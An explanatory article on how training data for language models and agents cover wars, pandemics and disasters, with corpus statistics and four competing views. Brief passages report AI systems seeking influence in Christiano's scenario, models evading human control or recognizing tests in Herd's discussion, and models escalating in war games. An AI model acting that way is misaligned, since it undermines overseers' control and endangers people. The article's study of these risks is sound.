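# How well AI training data represent wars, pandemics and other rare catastrophes

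## What training data are, and what it would mean for them to cover a crisis

Training data are the text, examples and practice tasks from which an AI system learns. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns from trillions of words, most of which developers collect from the public web. Many of these models now also act as agents, using software to do tasks such as placing orders, editing files and filling in forms. Some will be in use when the next war, pandemic or great earthquake begins.

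It is harder to judge whether training data would help an agent decide what to do in a new catastrophe than to measure how much of the data depicts catastrophes. A model could learn from millions of pages about pandemics and still be badly prepared for the decisions it would have to make in a single afternoon during one.

### The stages of training

A new model starts as a network of random numbers, called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed it a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the resulting base model is generally not yet suited to any practical job. Developers then adapt it with much smaller datasets, the post-training data.

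Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has one of the fullest public records of the whole sequence. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data for every stage along with the models. Their pretraining corpus came to about 5.9 trillion tokens, roughly three quarters of it web pages and most of the rest academic PDFs and computer code. Pretraining and two short follow-up stages on selected text took about 47 of the 56 days needed for the larger model. Olmo 3 is a year old and small compared with the leading commercial models, whose makers publish far less. But the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same sequence of stages for a newer open model.

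Models learn facts, vocabulary and what usually follows what from pretraining, which may also shape how they behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining text about AI systems affects how well aligned the finished model is. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in training documents and those that models expressed on eight policy issues. The pattern was already present in most base models. A correlation over eight issues is weak evidence of cause, but it counts against the view that pretraining supplies only knowledge and later stages add all the behavior.

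The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers pair prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, this is how a model learns to recognize and respond to instructions. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 2.25 million examples, and other language models wrote most of the answers.

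A preference comparison pairs a better response with a worse one. In the older method, people rank responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and training shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs, mostly by taking the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a much weaker model. Such comparisons can teach a model which of two answers is more careful or more capable, but nobody tests the advice in either answer by following it.

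Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which the model's actions have consequences. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI, describe an environment as a set of actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. A task adds an instruction and a grader. For instance, the environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the task might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region. The model makes many attempts, the grader scores them, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. Olmo 3's training used roughly 100,000 prompts at this stage, in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

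There is a limit on what practice can teach, and it matters for catastrophes. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, set out the arithmetic of a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization. It gives attempt *i* an advantage of

(rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ),

where rᵢ is the attempt's score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group, and δ is a small constant. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 tries. A simulated disaster that always defeats the model would therefore be useless for this kind of training until practice on easier cases had brought it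 within reach.

### One afternoon in an outbreak

In an invented case, an AI agent manages supplies for a city hospital in the second week of an outbreak of an unknown disease. The regional health office reports that the disease spreads through the air, which would make respirator masks the urgent purchase. Doctors at a neighboring hospital report that it spreads by touch, which would favor gloves and gowns. The warehouse data feed failed overnight, so the agent's stock figures are fourteen hours old. Any order above a fixed sum needs approval from a supervisor, who is not answering. It is four o'clock, and the supplier stops taking orders at six.

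The agent can buy masks or gowns, divide the money between them, exceed its limit, look for someone else with authority, or wait. Staff fall ill if the hospital runs out of the right item, and other hospitals go without if it buys far too much.

All of this together is the agent's decision context: what a decision-maker has at the moment of choice, including partial information, available actions, deadlines, authority and stakes. Li and colleagues give most of it a formal shape. They treat an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the true state of the world stays hidden and the agent receives only observations of it. At step *t* the agent has a history,

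hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ),

made up of the observations *o*, actions *a* and rewards *r* so far, and its policy π(aₜ | hₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action. In the hospital, the hidden state includes how the disease spreads and what is on the warehouse shelves. The two reports are observations that cannot both be the whole truth, and the frozen stock figure is an observation that has stopped following the state. Deadlines and limits of authority have no symbol of their own. A designer would have to build them into the permitted actions and the rules for what each action causes.

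Three sorts of document might later hold some trace of that afternoon.

| | News story, next morning | Official inquiry, two years later | Live log |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the disease spreads | One version, or a line about disagreement among experts | The settled answer, and who had it first | Both reports, with their times of arrival |
| Warehouse feed | Probably nothing | A finding on the computer failure | Last good reading at 02:00, then error codes |
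| Supervisor | Nothing | An entry in the timeline, perhaps a criticism | Three unanswered calls |
| Options | Nothing | The choice, and one that the panel would have preferred | The order; other options only if someone typed them in |
| Outcome | A shortage, if one has appeared | Infections among staff, surplus or shortage, recommendations | Nothing after the end of the shift |

Topical coverage is how much text is about a kind of event. All three documents add to it, and a hundred reprints of the news story would add much more. Decision coverage is how much training material shows the situations in which people had to make decisions during such an event, along with their choices and the consequences. The reprints add nothing to decision coverage, and even the log is not enough by itself, because it ends before anyone knows whether the order was right. A good training case would need to combine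 the log's account of four o'clock with the inquiry's account of what followed.

Topical coverage is easier to count than decision coverage. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to sort a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics, such as health or history, and separately into 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. Topic and format were nearly independent, with a normalized mutual information of about 0.10 (zero would mean that one label gives no information about the other). A count of pages on health is therefore a poor guide to what sort of pages they are. Format is closer to what an agent would need, because it includes a page's style, intent and venue. But counting decision coverage would require a label for whether a page describes a choice as things stood when someone had to make it, and a page's format doesn't determine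 that.

If the agent's training held little of this sort, it faces distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training and those it meets in use. For example, the data feeds in its practice tasks may always have worked, and the simulated supervisor may always have replied. The size of the shift varies from case to case, and a shift does not by itself mean failure, since people and models both cope with many situations they have not met before. Developers could reduce it by building environments with broken feeds and absent supervisors. Li and colleagues explain that simulations are useful because real-world practice is costly, dangerous and impossible to rerun, which is especially true of disasters. They add that hand-built simulations are expensive and cover a limited range of scenarios.

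### From the event to the training set

Between the hospital and a model's parameters lies a chain of selections, and a case can drop out at any of them.

Somebody has to write down what happens in a crisis before it can enter training data. A hurried conversation in a corridor leaves no text. Most of what people write in an emergency sits in private systems, where a crawler (a program that copies web pages) cannot reach it. The crawler that collected PDFs for Olmo 3 also obeyed websites' requests to stay out and did not go around paywalls. The web crawls behind Olmo 3 end on December 31, 2024, so its corpus has no web page about any crisis that began later.

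Filtering removes most of what the crawlers collect. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules against spam, adult content, repetition, excess symbols, very short or very long pages, and languages other than English reduced these to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, under 4 percent of the original number. Much of the discarded material was junk or copies, so the specific rules are a better guide than the percentage to what was lost about crises. A log full of times and error codes is the sort of page that a limit on symbols removes. Among near-identical pages, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date. If a health ministry's bulletin changed by a few figures each day, the dataset might therefore keep only the final version, which would no longer show the earlier uncertainty.

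The team filtered the PDFs by different rules. It removed documents with sensitive personal details unless they were of a type meant for the public, a proper precaution that would exclude most hospital records. It also dropped PDFs with more than 30 percent tables or more than 20 percent numbers, in a round of filtering that cut the collection from 148 million documents to 108 million. An outbreak report made up largely of case counts could easily exceed those limits.

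Developers use only part of the text that survives, and they use some of it more heavily than the rest. They score pages with quality filters and choose how much of each subject to include. For Olmo 3, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and picked the proportions that did best on a set of test questions, which favored science, medical knowledge, mathematics and code. This method may increase the share of text about epidemics, but it gives no weight to text that would be useful only in an emergency, unless one of the tests resembles an emergency. The team also saved small but valuable sources for the shorter stage after main pretraining, judging that they would have little effect among the trillions of tokens in the main stage. A few thousand excellent emergency logs would be a source of that size, and would have an effect only if someone decided to include them in the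 later stage.

A subject's share of the data can shrink again between pretraining and post-training. Ceron and colleagues classed about 5.4 percent of the documents in their pretraining samples as politically engaged, against about 2.5 percent in the post-training sets. These figures cannot be used as estimates for crises, but they show that a subject's share of the pretraining corpus is a poor guide to its share of the material that trains a model to respond and act.

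### Where the worry came from

The fear that automated systems would fail in a crisis because it is unfamiliar predates today's AI agents. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, imagines several ways in which advanced AI might go wrong. Much of the essay concerns systems that come to seek influence for themselves. In his scenario, the trouble begins with these systems, and unfamiliar conditions then add to it.

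Christiano thought an unrecoverable catastrophe would probably come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In *What failure looks like*, a local shock causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which moves other systems further from their training conditions, and those begin to fail too. He did not expect people to do much better, because fear and the collapse of ordinary incentives would cause widespread human failures at the same time.

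This can happen only if systems perform worse outside their training conditions and many of them do so at the same time. The essay describes how both conditions could arise but gives no measurements of either. Christiano also did not present this as the most likely future. In the discussion below the essay, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

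The second condition has since become easier to believe, at least for models whose developers draw on the same material. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 shares seven training datasets with SmolLM3 and seven with Marin 8B, both also open models. If the agents at the hospital, its supplier and the hospital next door had all learned from overlapping data, a situation missing from one agent's training would quite likely be missing from the others' too, and all three would face it in the same week.

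## Four views on whether crises are covered

People disagree about whether an outbreak like the hospital's would be missing from the agents' training, but few have argued this as a general question about training data. The relevant arguments come from economists who study banking crises, scholars of war, meteorologists and researchers who sort disaster messages, and most of them were writing about something else. Their work supports four answers: that the record of past catastrophes is ample, that it is the wrong kind of record, that a model can handle new crises without it because they consist of familiar parts, and that developers can create the cases missing from it.

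### The ample record

Catastrophes are much less rare in language models' training data than in history, because people write so much about them. A war leaves daily dispatches, then memoirs, trial records, official histories and decades of scholarly disputes, while a quiet year in a quiet province leaves tax returns and a few wedding notices in the local paper.

A language model also learns from far more accounts of catastrophes than anyone could read. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens is roughly 4.4 trillion words, at the usual rate of three quarters of a word per token. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would read about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. If only one word in 2,000 of the corpus concerned catastrophes (a share picked for illustration), the model would still have trained on as many words about catastrophes as that person could read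 in total.

Some of this text was produced during a crisis, before anyone knew how it would end. Recordings from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 preserve the arguments among President Kennedy's advisers over air strikes and blockades. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study in which language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, puts these deliberations at 260,000 words over 43 hours of meetings. Payne gives the figure only to show how much his models wrote, but it helps the case for an ample record because it shows that at least one crisis left a long account of people deciding what to do.

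Researchers tend to state the premise of this view in passing, while making other points. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, write that pretraining corpora document major geopolitical events extensively. They treat this as a problem, because it is hard to test a model on a war when its training data include the outcome. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, observes that digitized archives, scanned manuscripts and oral histories are now too extensive for any person or team to process by hand, and recommends models as tools for historians. Neither work states that training on so much text would prepare a model to act in a crisis, and at most they imply it.

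*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models are only as good as their training data and process, and that they cannot detect when relevant context is missing. If so, a model trained on a million pages that all leave out the same thing would not detect the omission.

### The wrong record

The most detailed argument that the data cover crises poorly is about finance. The economists Daníelsson and Uthemann (2023) begin *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* with how rare crises are. The financial system produces petabytes of data a day, nearly all of it about ordinary days, while a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in about one year out of 43.

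Each serious crisis is also new in its details, almost by definition, because supervisors would have headed off one they recognized. They learn which data mattered only when it is too late to prevent the damage. Before 2008, banks packaged risky American mortgages into complex securities and kept the safest and the riskiest slices themselves. In hindsight this was clearly the main channel of the crisis, but at the time it was one signal among an enormous number, most of them false alarms. Daníelsson and Uthemann add the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 point that people change their behavior when policy changes, so earlier patterns stop holding. For example, a rescue in one crisis changes what banks expect, and therefore how they act, in the next.

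In *AI and financial stability*, slides for a conference talk, Daníelsson (2025) uses "wrong way risk" to mean that AI has the least knowledge when people need it most.

Daníelsson and Uthemann had in mind a system that learns from financial data and maximizes some objective, not a language model that has read fifty histories of 2008. Their point about rarity is weaker for text, since writers keep returning to the same few crises. Their point about knowing what matters applies better. A history of 2008 gives mortgage securities a prominence they did not have in 2006, so its reader learns that they mattered but not how they looked among the false alarms. Li, Li and Zhou make the same complaint about war. A major conflict can look almost inevitable in retrospect, but people at the time had to interpret contradictory signals without knowing which would prove decisive. They also worry that a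 model asked to judge a past moment may draw on outcomes it learned from later text, a problem that later sections call hindsight leakage.

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, says that no training data exist for fighting a nuclear war. He does not think conventional wars fill the gap, because no two are the same. He gives the example of counterinsurgency data from Iraq and Afghanistan, which offer poor parallels for today's conflicts. Jensen, in *Addressing the National Security Implications of AI*, told a US Senate committee that crises are "by definition outliers" and therefore awkward to analyze statistically. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue in economic terms that as machine learning makes prediction cheaper, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, and that both may be scarce in war.

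The record may also be lopsided because people write about what interests them. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, describes war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University had language models act as strategic decision-makers. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she said, adding that nobody really knew why. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, her team suspects the training data, because the existing literature focuses on conflicts and how they escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed much the same explanation as a hypothesis that still needed testing. Schneider co-wrote that paper, so both explanations come from the same group.

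The idea is plausible. A border incident that two officers settle by telephone may leave only a line in a log, and Daníelsson similarly points out that nobody knows about the financial crises that someone prevented. But *When the world's at stake*, an article in the online security magazine War on the Rocks, describes games in which the models kept finding ways out of the confrontation until one side was given the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. The goal a model is given may therefore matter more here than what it has read.

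There is less evidence for the complaint that the record comes from too few places. Sánchez, Sarmiento and colleagues (2022) note in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Domain Crisis Classification for Low-Resource Scenarios* that most research on identifying crisis messages deals with English, so when a disaster strikes, the labeled examples are often in the wrong language. Their observation concerns labeled tweets rather than the whole web.

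Crises may be underrepresented partly because of how researchers choose their data. *Language Modeling for the Future of Finance* (2025), a survey, finds that researchers' use of financial data dips for the years around 2009 and 2020, which would show how a model behaves under stress. The survey attributes this to the difficulty of getting the data.

### Familiar parts

The agent in the hospital faces a shortage, two contradictory reports, a dead data feed, an unreachable supervisor and a deadline. Each of these problems occurs somewhere every week without a catastrophe. Warehouse manuals cover shortages, engineers write up failed data feeds, and military memoirs often describe officers who could not reach headquarters. The only new things about the outbreak are the disease and the arrival of all five problems on one afternoon.

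A simple calculation shows why this view is appealing. If there were twenty such difficulties and each crisis consisted of any five, there would be 15,504 different crises, more than history could ever supply. A model capable of compositional generalization, which means handling a new situation by combining separately learned parts, would need good examples of only the twenty difficulties.

The support for this view is also mostly implied. Sánchez and colleagues conclude that crises share some characteristics across disaster types and languages. They studied how to sort messages by whether they related to a crisis, which is very different from deciding whom to evacuate. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (2025), a survey, attributes the promise of language models in disasters to general abilities, such as understanding context and reasoning logically. This suggests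 its authors don't think that promise depends entirely on a model having read about the relevant disaster.

Payne comes closest to stating the view. His models reasoned about thresholds and small, graduated steps, ideas that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn set out in 1965. The prompts did not explain these ideas in detail, so Payne concludes that the models worked out the logic from the situation. They may equally have learned it from their training data, since strategists have discussed Kahn for sixty years and the prompts used phrases such as "escalation control". The result is therefore just as consistent with ample coverage of crises in the training data.

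Daníelsson and Uthemann give better support for the premise, though they reject the conclusion. They write that every financial crisis grows out of the same vulnerabilities. Institutions borrow too much, they rush for the assets that are safest and easiest to sell when frightened, and the system is so opaque that they stop trusting one another. But Daníelsson and Uthemann add that these are concepts, and an authority trying to stop a crisis has to deal with details, which are different every time.

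An agent can sometimes look up the details of a crisis as it happens, so those who think crises are made of familiar parts can argue that the training data need not contain those details. But Daníelsson and Uthemann point out that in 2008 nobody had an overview of the whole market in the failing securities, because separate institutions held the information and did not share it. An agent good at combining what it knew would have lacked that overview too. This limit would have applied to any decision-maker, so it is a reason not to rely on an agent, but it does not show that the agent's training was at fault.

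The parts of a crisis may also change one another. Daníelsson describes a bank's choice when a shock arrives. If the shock is minor, the bank does best to hold its assets, or even buy more. If it is the start of a crisis, the first to sell get the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. The right choice therefore depends on what the other banks are about to do, and they face the same decision. A model could describe falling prices and nervous competitors accurately on their own and still fail to predict how they interact.

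Two studies of image recognition add to the doubt. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built large training sets that contained no images in the style of the test images, and found that the old difficulties with unfamiliar styles persisted. They concluded that large-scale data "merely obscures" the problem. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) likewise finds a need for methods that work when the pretraining data contained nothing similar to the test images. Neither study concerns language models making decisions, but both show how easily a model can appear to generalize when it has seen something close to the test during training.

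### Manufactured cases

In *Beyond the Norm*, a survey of artificial data for extreme events, Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025) argue that researchers should generate examples of these events because learning methods need many examples and extreme events are too rare to provide them. Most of the methods they review produce numbers or images, such as rainfall patterns and market prices. Their classification of techniques has only one entry for work based on language models. Extending the argument to synthetic scenarios, which are invented situations in which somebody has to decide something, is natural but goes beyond most of what they surveyed.

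In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) apply the idea to hurricanes. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. They argue that weather records are too short to contain many of the extremes worth preparing for, so they take an ordinary storm in a weather model and adjust its starting conditions until it becomes extreme. They admit that the method shows what could happen but not how likely it is.

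*AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organization, proposes a similar approach for war. Its proposed platform would supplement good data with artificial data and run thousands of simulations of how a conflict might begin.

Seth Herd's *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, is the version most relevant to an agent that has to make choices. It concerns how AI systems themselves behave when the stakes are high, for instance whether they would evade human control. Herd would rather train them on generated examples of high-stakes decisions than hope that good conduct in small tasks extends to large ones.

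He explains the reasoning with the example of a network that has learned from forks with three and five tines. A fork with four tines lies in a "lake", a gap with training examples on nearly every side, and the network may well handle it. A fork with six tines lies in a "bay", which is open on one side. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far out at sea. Generated examples can fill in the lakes and bays. Defenders of the familiar-parts view in effect expect the next catastrophe to fall in a lake. One reader warned that this picture is too reassuring, because a model's internal representations have thousands of dimensions, and in such a space even a short step in a random direction almost always ends at sea.

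Another reader asked why, if developers had a process that could produce good decisions for new situations, they would not use it to make the decisions directly. Herd replied that training is more efficient and turns explicit instructions into something closer to habit. This is a fair answer if the generated decisions are good, but it doesn't show that they are, and for an unprecedented disaster there are no known correct decisions to check them against.

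Invented cases may also look invented. A reader told Herd that Anthropic had already tried much the same thing with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, which made the model more likely to recognize tests. Herd accepted the correction and called it bad news. Someone else in the discussion had the opposite worry, that a model might mistake a real but very strange situation for a test. An agent trained on too many invented cases could, for example, treat a real epidemic as a drill.

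### Which views fit together

The "ample record" and "wrong record" views can both be true of the same corpus, because the first is about how much text covers crises as a topic and the second is about how well that text covers the decisions people face in them. The views conflict only when someone infers from the amount of text that a model will make good decisions in a crisis.

People who think the record inadequate often want to supplement it with simulated data, as Gu and colleagues and Hakim and Agrawal do. This works best when the simulation can draw on something besides the record. A weather model rests largely on physical equations that also hold for storms that have never occurred, although Hakim and Agrawal caution that theirs was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. The designer of a simulated bank run has no such equations and must assume how frightened banks behave.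 Daníelsson objects that nobody sees those reactions until the stress arrives. One can therefore consistently trust simulated hurricanes while distrusting simulated bank runs.

The familiar parts view requires an ample record only in a modest sense: the parts of a catastrophe must be covered somewhere, but good accounts of whole catastrophes aren't needed. Someone could believe that histories of pandemics are useless for deciding anything and still think that ordinary writing about hospitals and supply chains is enough. If that person is right, manufactured cases are less necessary. But a language model that invents a crisis is also combining things it has read, so anyone who trusts its scenarios already accepts part of the argument for familiar parts.

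### The questions that divide them

Five questions separate the views, and most of them are open to evidence.

| Question | The answer must be yes for | The answer can be no for |
|---|---|---|
| Do training corpora hold a great deal of text about catastrophes? | Ample record | Wrong record; manufactured cases; familiar parts, if everyday emergencies are well covered |
| Does more text make a model more competent? | Ample record; manufactured cases, for the text that developers add | Wrong record; familiar parts |
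| Does the text show decisions truthfully, as they stood at the time? | Ample record; familiar parts, at least for everyday emergencies | Wrong record; manufactured cases, where a simulator can supply the outcomes |
| Does learning transfer to new events? | Ample record; familiar parts; manufactured cases | Wrong record |
| Do invented cases resemble real ones? | Manufactured cases | Ample record; wrong record; familiar parts |

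Transfer matters to every view that offers any reassurance, because the next catastrophe will not exactly match one in the archives or one from a simulator.

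## How much text about wars, pandemics and disasters the corpora hold

Counting the crisis text in a pretraining corpus would test whether the record is ample, but published counts are scarce. Researchers have instead measured the shares of broader subjects, such as politics and health, which set an upper limit on the amount of crisis text but don't show the actual amount.

### Sorting 200 billion tokens

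The best-documented measurement comes from WebOrganizer, a tool Wettig and colleagues used to sort 200 billion tokens by topic and format. They started with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then used rules to filter out junk and removed duplicates.

The team chose its 24 topics and 24 formats by drafting categories, trying them on sample pages with a large language model, and merging those that were rare or hard to tell apart. Labeling the whole corpus with the large model would have cost too much, so the team trained two small classifiers, first on a million labels from a cheap model and then on 80,000 from the large one. On pages where the large model was confident, the topic classifier chose the same label 93.5 percent of the time.

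By topic, politics made up 7.9 percent of the tokens and health 6.5 percent. By format, news articles made up 9.0 percent. The topic and format figures overlap because every page has both, so a newspaper report on an election counts towards both politics and news.

WebOrganizer has no category for war, epidemics or disasters. Its politics category includes geopolitics, but also election campaigns, legislation, social issues and protests. Its health category includes wellness, nutrition and veterinary science. Each page also gets only one topic, whichever is most prominent, so text about a single flood could be split among finance and business (insurance claims), science and technology (hydrology) and history (a centenary article). All three of WebOrganizer's headline figures are therefore proxies for the amount of text about these events, and the share of politics could stay the same while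 the share about war doubled.

The "news article" label covers only journalists' reports on current events. Memoirs, editorials and long magazine pieces count as nonfiction writing (6.6 percent), while interviews and transcripts of court hearings count as audio transcripts (2.5 percent). Announcements by companies, universities and government agencies count as organizational news (3.4 percent), which would most likely include a health ministry's outbreak bulletin.

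### What the filters keep

Wettig and colleagues compared two widely used quality filters, keeping each filter's highest-scoring pages up to a total of 30 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a small model trained to predict how a larger one would rate a page's educational value. DCLM-fasttext scores pages by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

The table gives each category's share of the selected text and, in brackets, what the share amounts to in billions of tokens.

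| Category | No quality filter | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.9% (2.4) | 8.5% (2.6) | 12.4% (3.7) |
| Health | 6.5% (2.0) | 14.3% (4.3) | 7.6% (2.3) |
| History | about 2.3% (0.7) | 9.0% (2.7) | 3.2% (1.0) |
| News articles | 9.0% (2.7) | 6.7% (2.0) | 3.9% (1.2) |
| Organizational news | 3.4% (1.0) | 2.6% (0.8) | 0.6% (0.2) |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% (2.0) | 13.7% (4.1) | 11.0% (3.3) |
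| Knowledge articles | 3.6% (1.1) | 15.2% (4.6) | 6.9% (2.1) |

Both filters increase the share of text on the topics where crises are most likely to appear and reduce the share of news. The losses are larger in absolute terms. A random selection of 30 billion tokens from 200 billion would keep 15 percent of every category. DCLM-fasttext keeps about 6.5 percent of the news text and under 3 percent of the organizational news. FineWeb-Edu keeps about a third of the health text and well over half of the knowledge articles, a category that includes encyclopedia entries.

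Such a selection probably contains more explanation of epidemics and less of what newspapers and ministries published during them. This is uncertain because the labels do not show which pages within a category the filter kept. To test how much that choice matters, Wettig and colleagues reproduced each filter's mix of topics and formats but picked the pages within each combination at random. This achieved 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on test questions, but only 35 percent of DCLM-fasttext's. Much of DCLM-fasttext's gain evidently comes from choosing between pages of the same topic and format. The news it keeps could therefore contain an unusually large amount of war reporting or almost none.

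Choosing training data to do well on the tests developers care about can reduce the share of news further. When the team searched for the mixture that would do best on two common benchmarks, one of academic knowledge and one of everyday common sense, the result was 3.1 percent news articles, 0.6 percent organizational news and 20.3 percent tutorials.

Another risk is that filters against offensive content discard good war reporting. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, labeled more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots for the chipmaker NVIDIA. Their category "sensitive subjects" consists mostly of news articles, including what they describe as well-written reports on topics such as war and protests. It had the third-highest proportion of high-quality pages of any subject, but it also scored high for toxicity, presumably because accounts of violence contain violent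 words.

When Parmar and colleagues weighted training data by toxicity alone, average accuracy on their tests fell from 56.8 percent to 55.0 or 53.6 percent, depending on the method. In a separate experiment, they selected text that resembled pages both low in toxicity and high in quality, and accuracy rose slightly. None of their tests measured knowledge of wars, so the effect on that knowledge is unknown.

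They also found that, among near-identical pages, keeping those from older sources gave better results than keeping the most recent. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recent copy of web pages, which risks losing a bulletin's early versions, as described above.

### Corpora in other languages

NVIDIA's multilingual classifier includes "sensitive subjects" among its 26 categories, and other teams have run it on their own corpora. In *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), Huang, Sun and colleagues used it to find medical text for a French language model. The classifier put 3.0 percent of 360 million French web pages under sensitive subjects, 6.1 percent under news and 5.2 percent under health.

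They then divided the health pages into 15 kinds. Public health, policy and programs accounted for 21.9 percent, advice for patients for 19.9 percent, and advertising for products and clinics for 14.5 percent. Health pages make up 5.2 percent of all the French pages, so public health makes up a little over 1.1 percent. Even this category is too broad to measure text about pandemics, since it covers insurance and cancer screening as well as epidemiology. The same calculation gives 2.3 percent for a collection of French PDFs, but that collection holds only 27.3 million documents, so adding all of them to the web pages would raise the combined share to only about 1.2 percent of documents.

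The Arabic figures look very different from the French ones. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, merged seven public Arabic corpora into one of 178 billion tokens. News made up 14.1 percent of it, sensitive subjects 8.5 percent and health 5.4 percent. Alrashed and Orabona attribute the 8.5 percent to religious and political content, so it is not a clear sign of the region's wars. The comparison with French is loose because the Arabic figures are shares of tokens and the French ones are shares of pages.

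It is also unclear whether the classifier puts war reports under news or sensitive subjects. *MrBERT* (2026), a paper on multilingual models, bases its category descriptions on a look through sample pages and defines news as journalism and current events. A war report fits that description as well as it fits sensitive subjects. Counting both categories would include a lot of text about football and local politics, while counting only sensitive subjects would miss an unknown number of war reports.

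Some news classifiers have labels for wars and disasters. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for news agencies, lists 17 top-level subjects, including "conflict, war and peace" and "disaster, accident and emergency incident". *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) applied this list to the news in a collection of 38 million texts in seven South Slavic languages, gathered in 2024. Both crisis labels fell below 10 percent of the news in all seven corpora. Only sport, politics, business, culture and human interest reached that share in any of them.

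The war and disaster labels each cover less than 10 percent of the news. The five common subjects cover about 60 percent, which leaves 40 percent for the other twelve and for texts that the classifier could not place. If the twelve shared all of it equally, each would have 3.3 percent, and war and disaster together would have 6.7 percent. This rough estimate depends on the assumption of equal shares, and it includes ordinary road accidents, which fall under the disaster label.

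News is also a far larger part of these corpora than of the English one. It makes up more than 70 percent of the texts in Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin, and 30 to 40 percent in Croatian and Slovenian. Under the equal-sharing assumption, war and disaster news would make up nearly 5 percent of all texts in a corpus that is 70 percent news, and between 2 and 3 percent in the Croatian corpus. These shares don't measure whose wars and disasters the texts describe, which a section below covers.

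A count could replace this arithmetic quite easily. *EMMediaTopic 1.0* (Kuzman and Ljubešić, 2024) contains 21,000 news texts in Catalan, Croatian, Greek and Slovenian, each with one of the 17 labels. The catalog entry gives no totals by label, but the labels are in the public file. GPT-4o, a language model, assigned them and agreed only moderately well with human labels (an F1 score of about 0.72, where 1 would be perfect). A count would still measure crisis news directly instead of inferring it from neighboring categories.

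Counting keywords would be an unreliable way to measure how much text a corpus holds about wars, pandemics and disasters. "War" also appears in film titles and in articles about price wars, and "outbreak" appears in articles about acne. A good page about evacuating a hospital might contain neither "disaster" nor "emergency". A keyword count could show how often a particular event appears if the event has a distinctive name.

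All these figures also depend on when the crawl took place, partly because of the surge in writing about COVID-19. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found only about a fifth of the texts from their 2021 and 2022 crawls in their 2024 crawl. The crawler may have missed some texts that were still online. Even so, a developer who crawls the web now will miss much of what people wrote during an earlier crisis unless someone archived it.

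### Publishers' opt-outs and dangerous biology

Two other removals are deliberate, and quality has nothing to do with either.

Publishers can ask crawlers to stay away, usually through a file called robots.txt that lists which parts of a site are off limits. Many news organizations object to AI companies using their work without payment, and some now block the companies' crawlers. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but the one that gathered PDFs for Olmo 3 complied with such requests. When developers comply, their corpora leave out work by people who report crises as they happen.

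If every news publisher in the WebOrganizer corpus withdrew, the corpus would lose at most 9.0 percent of its tokens, the share that is news articles. This figure excludes earlier losses, because pages that Common Crawl could not collect never entered the corpus's 200 billion tokens. Another 0.9 percent of the tokens came from pages cut short, for example by a paywall or a login screen, and the missing text could be much longer than the fragments.

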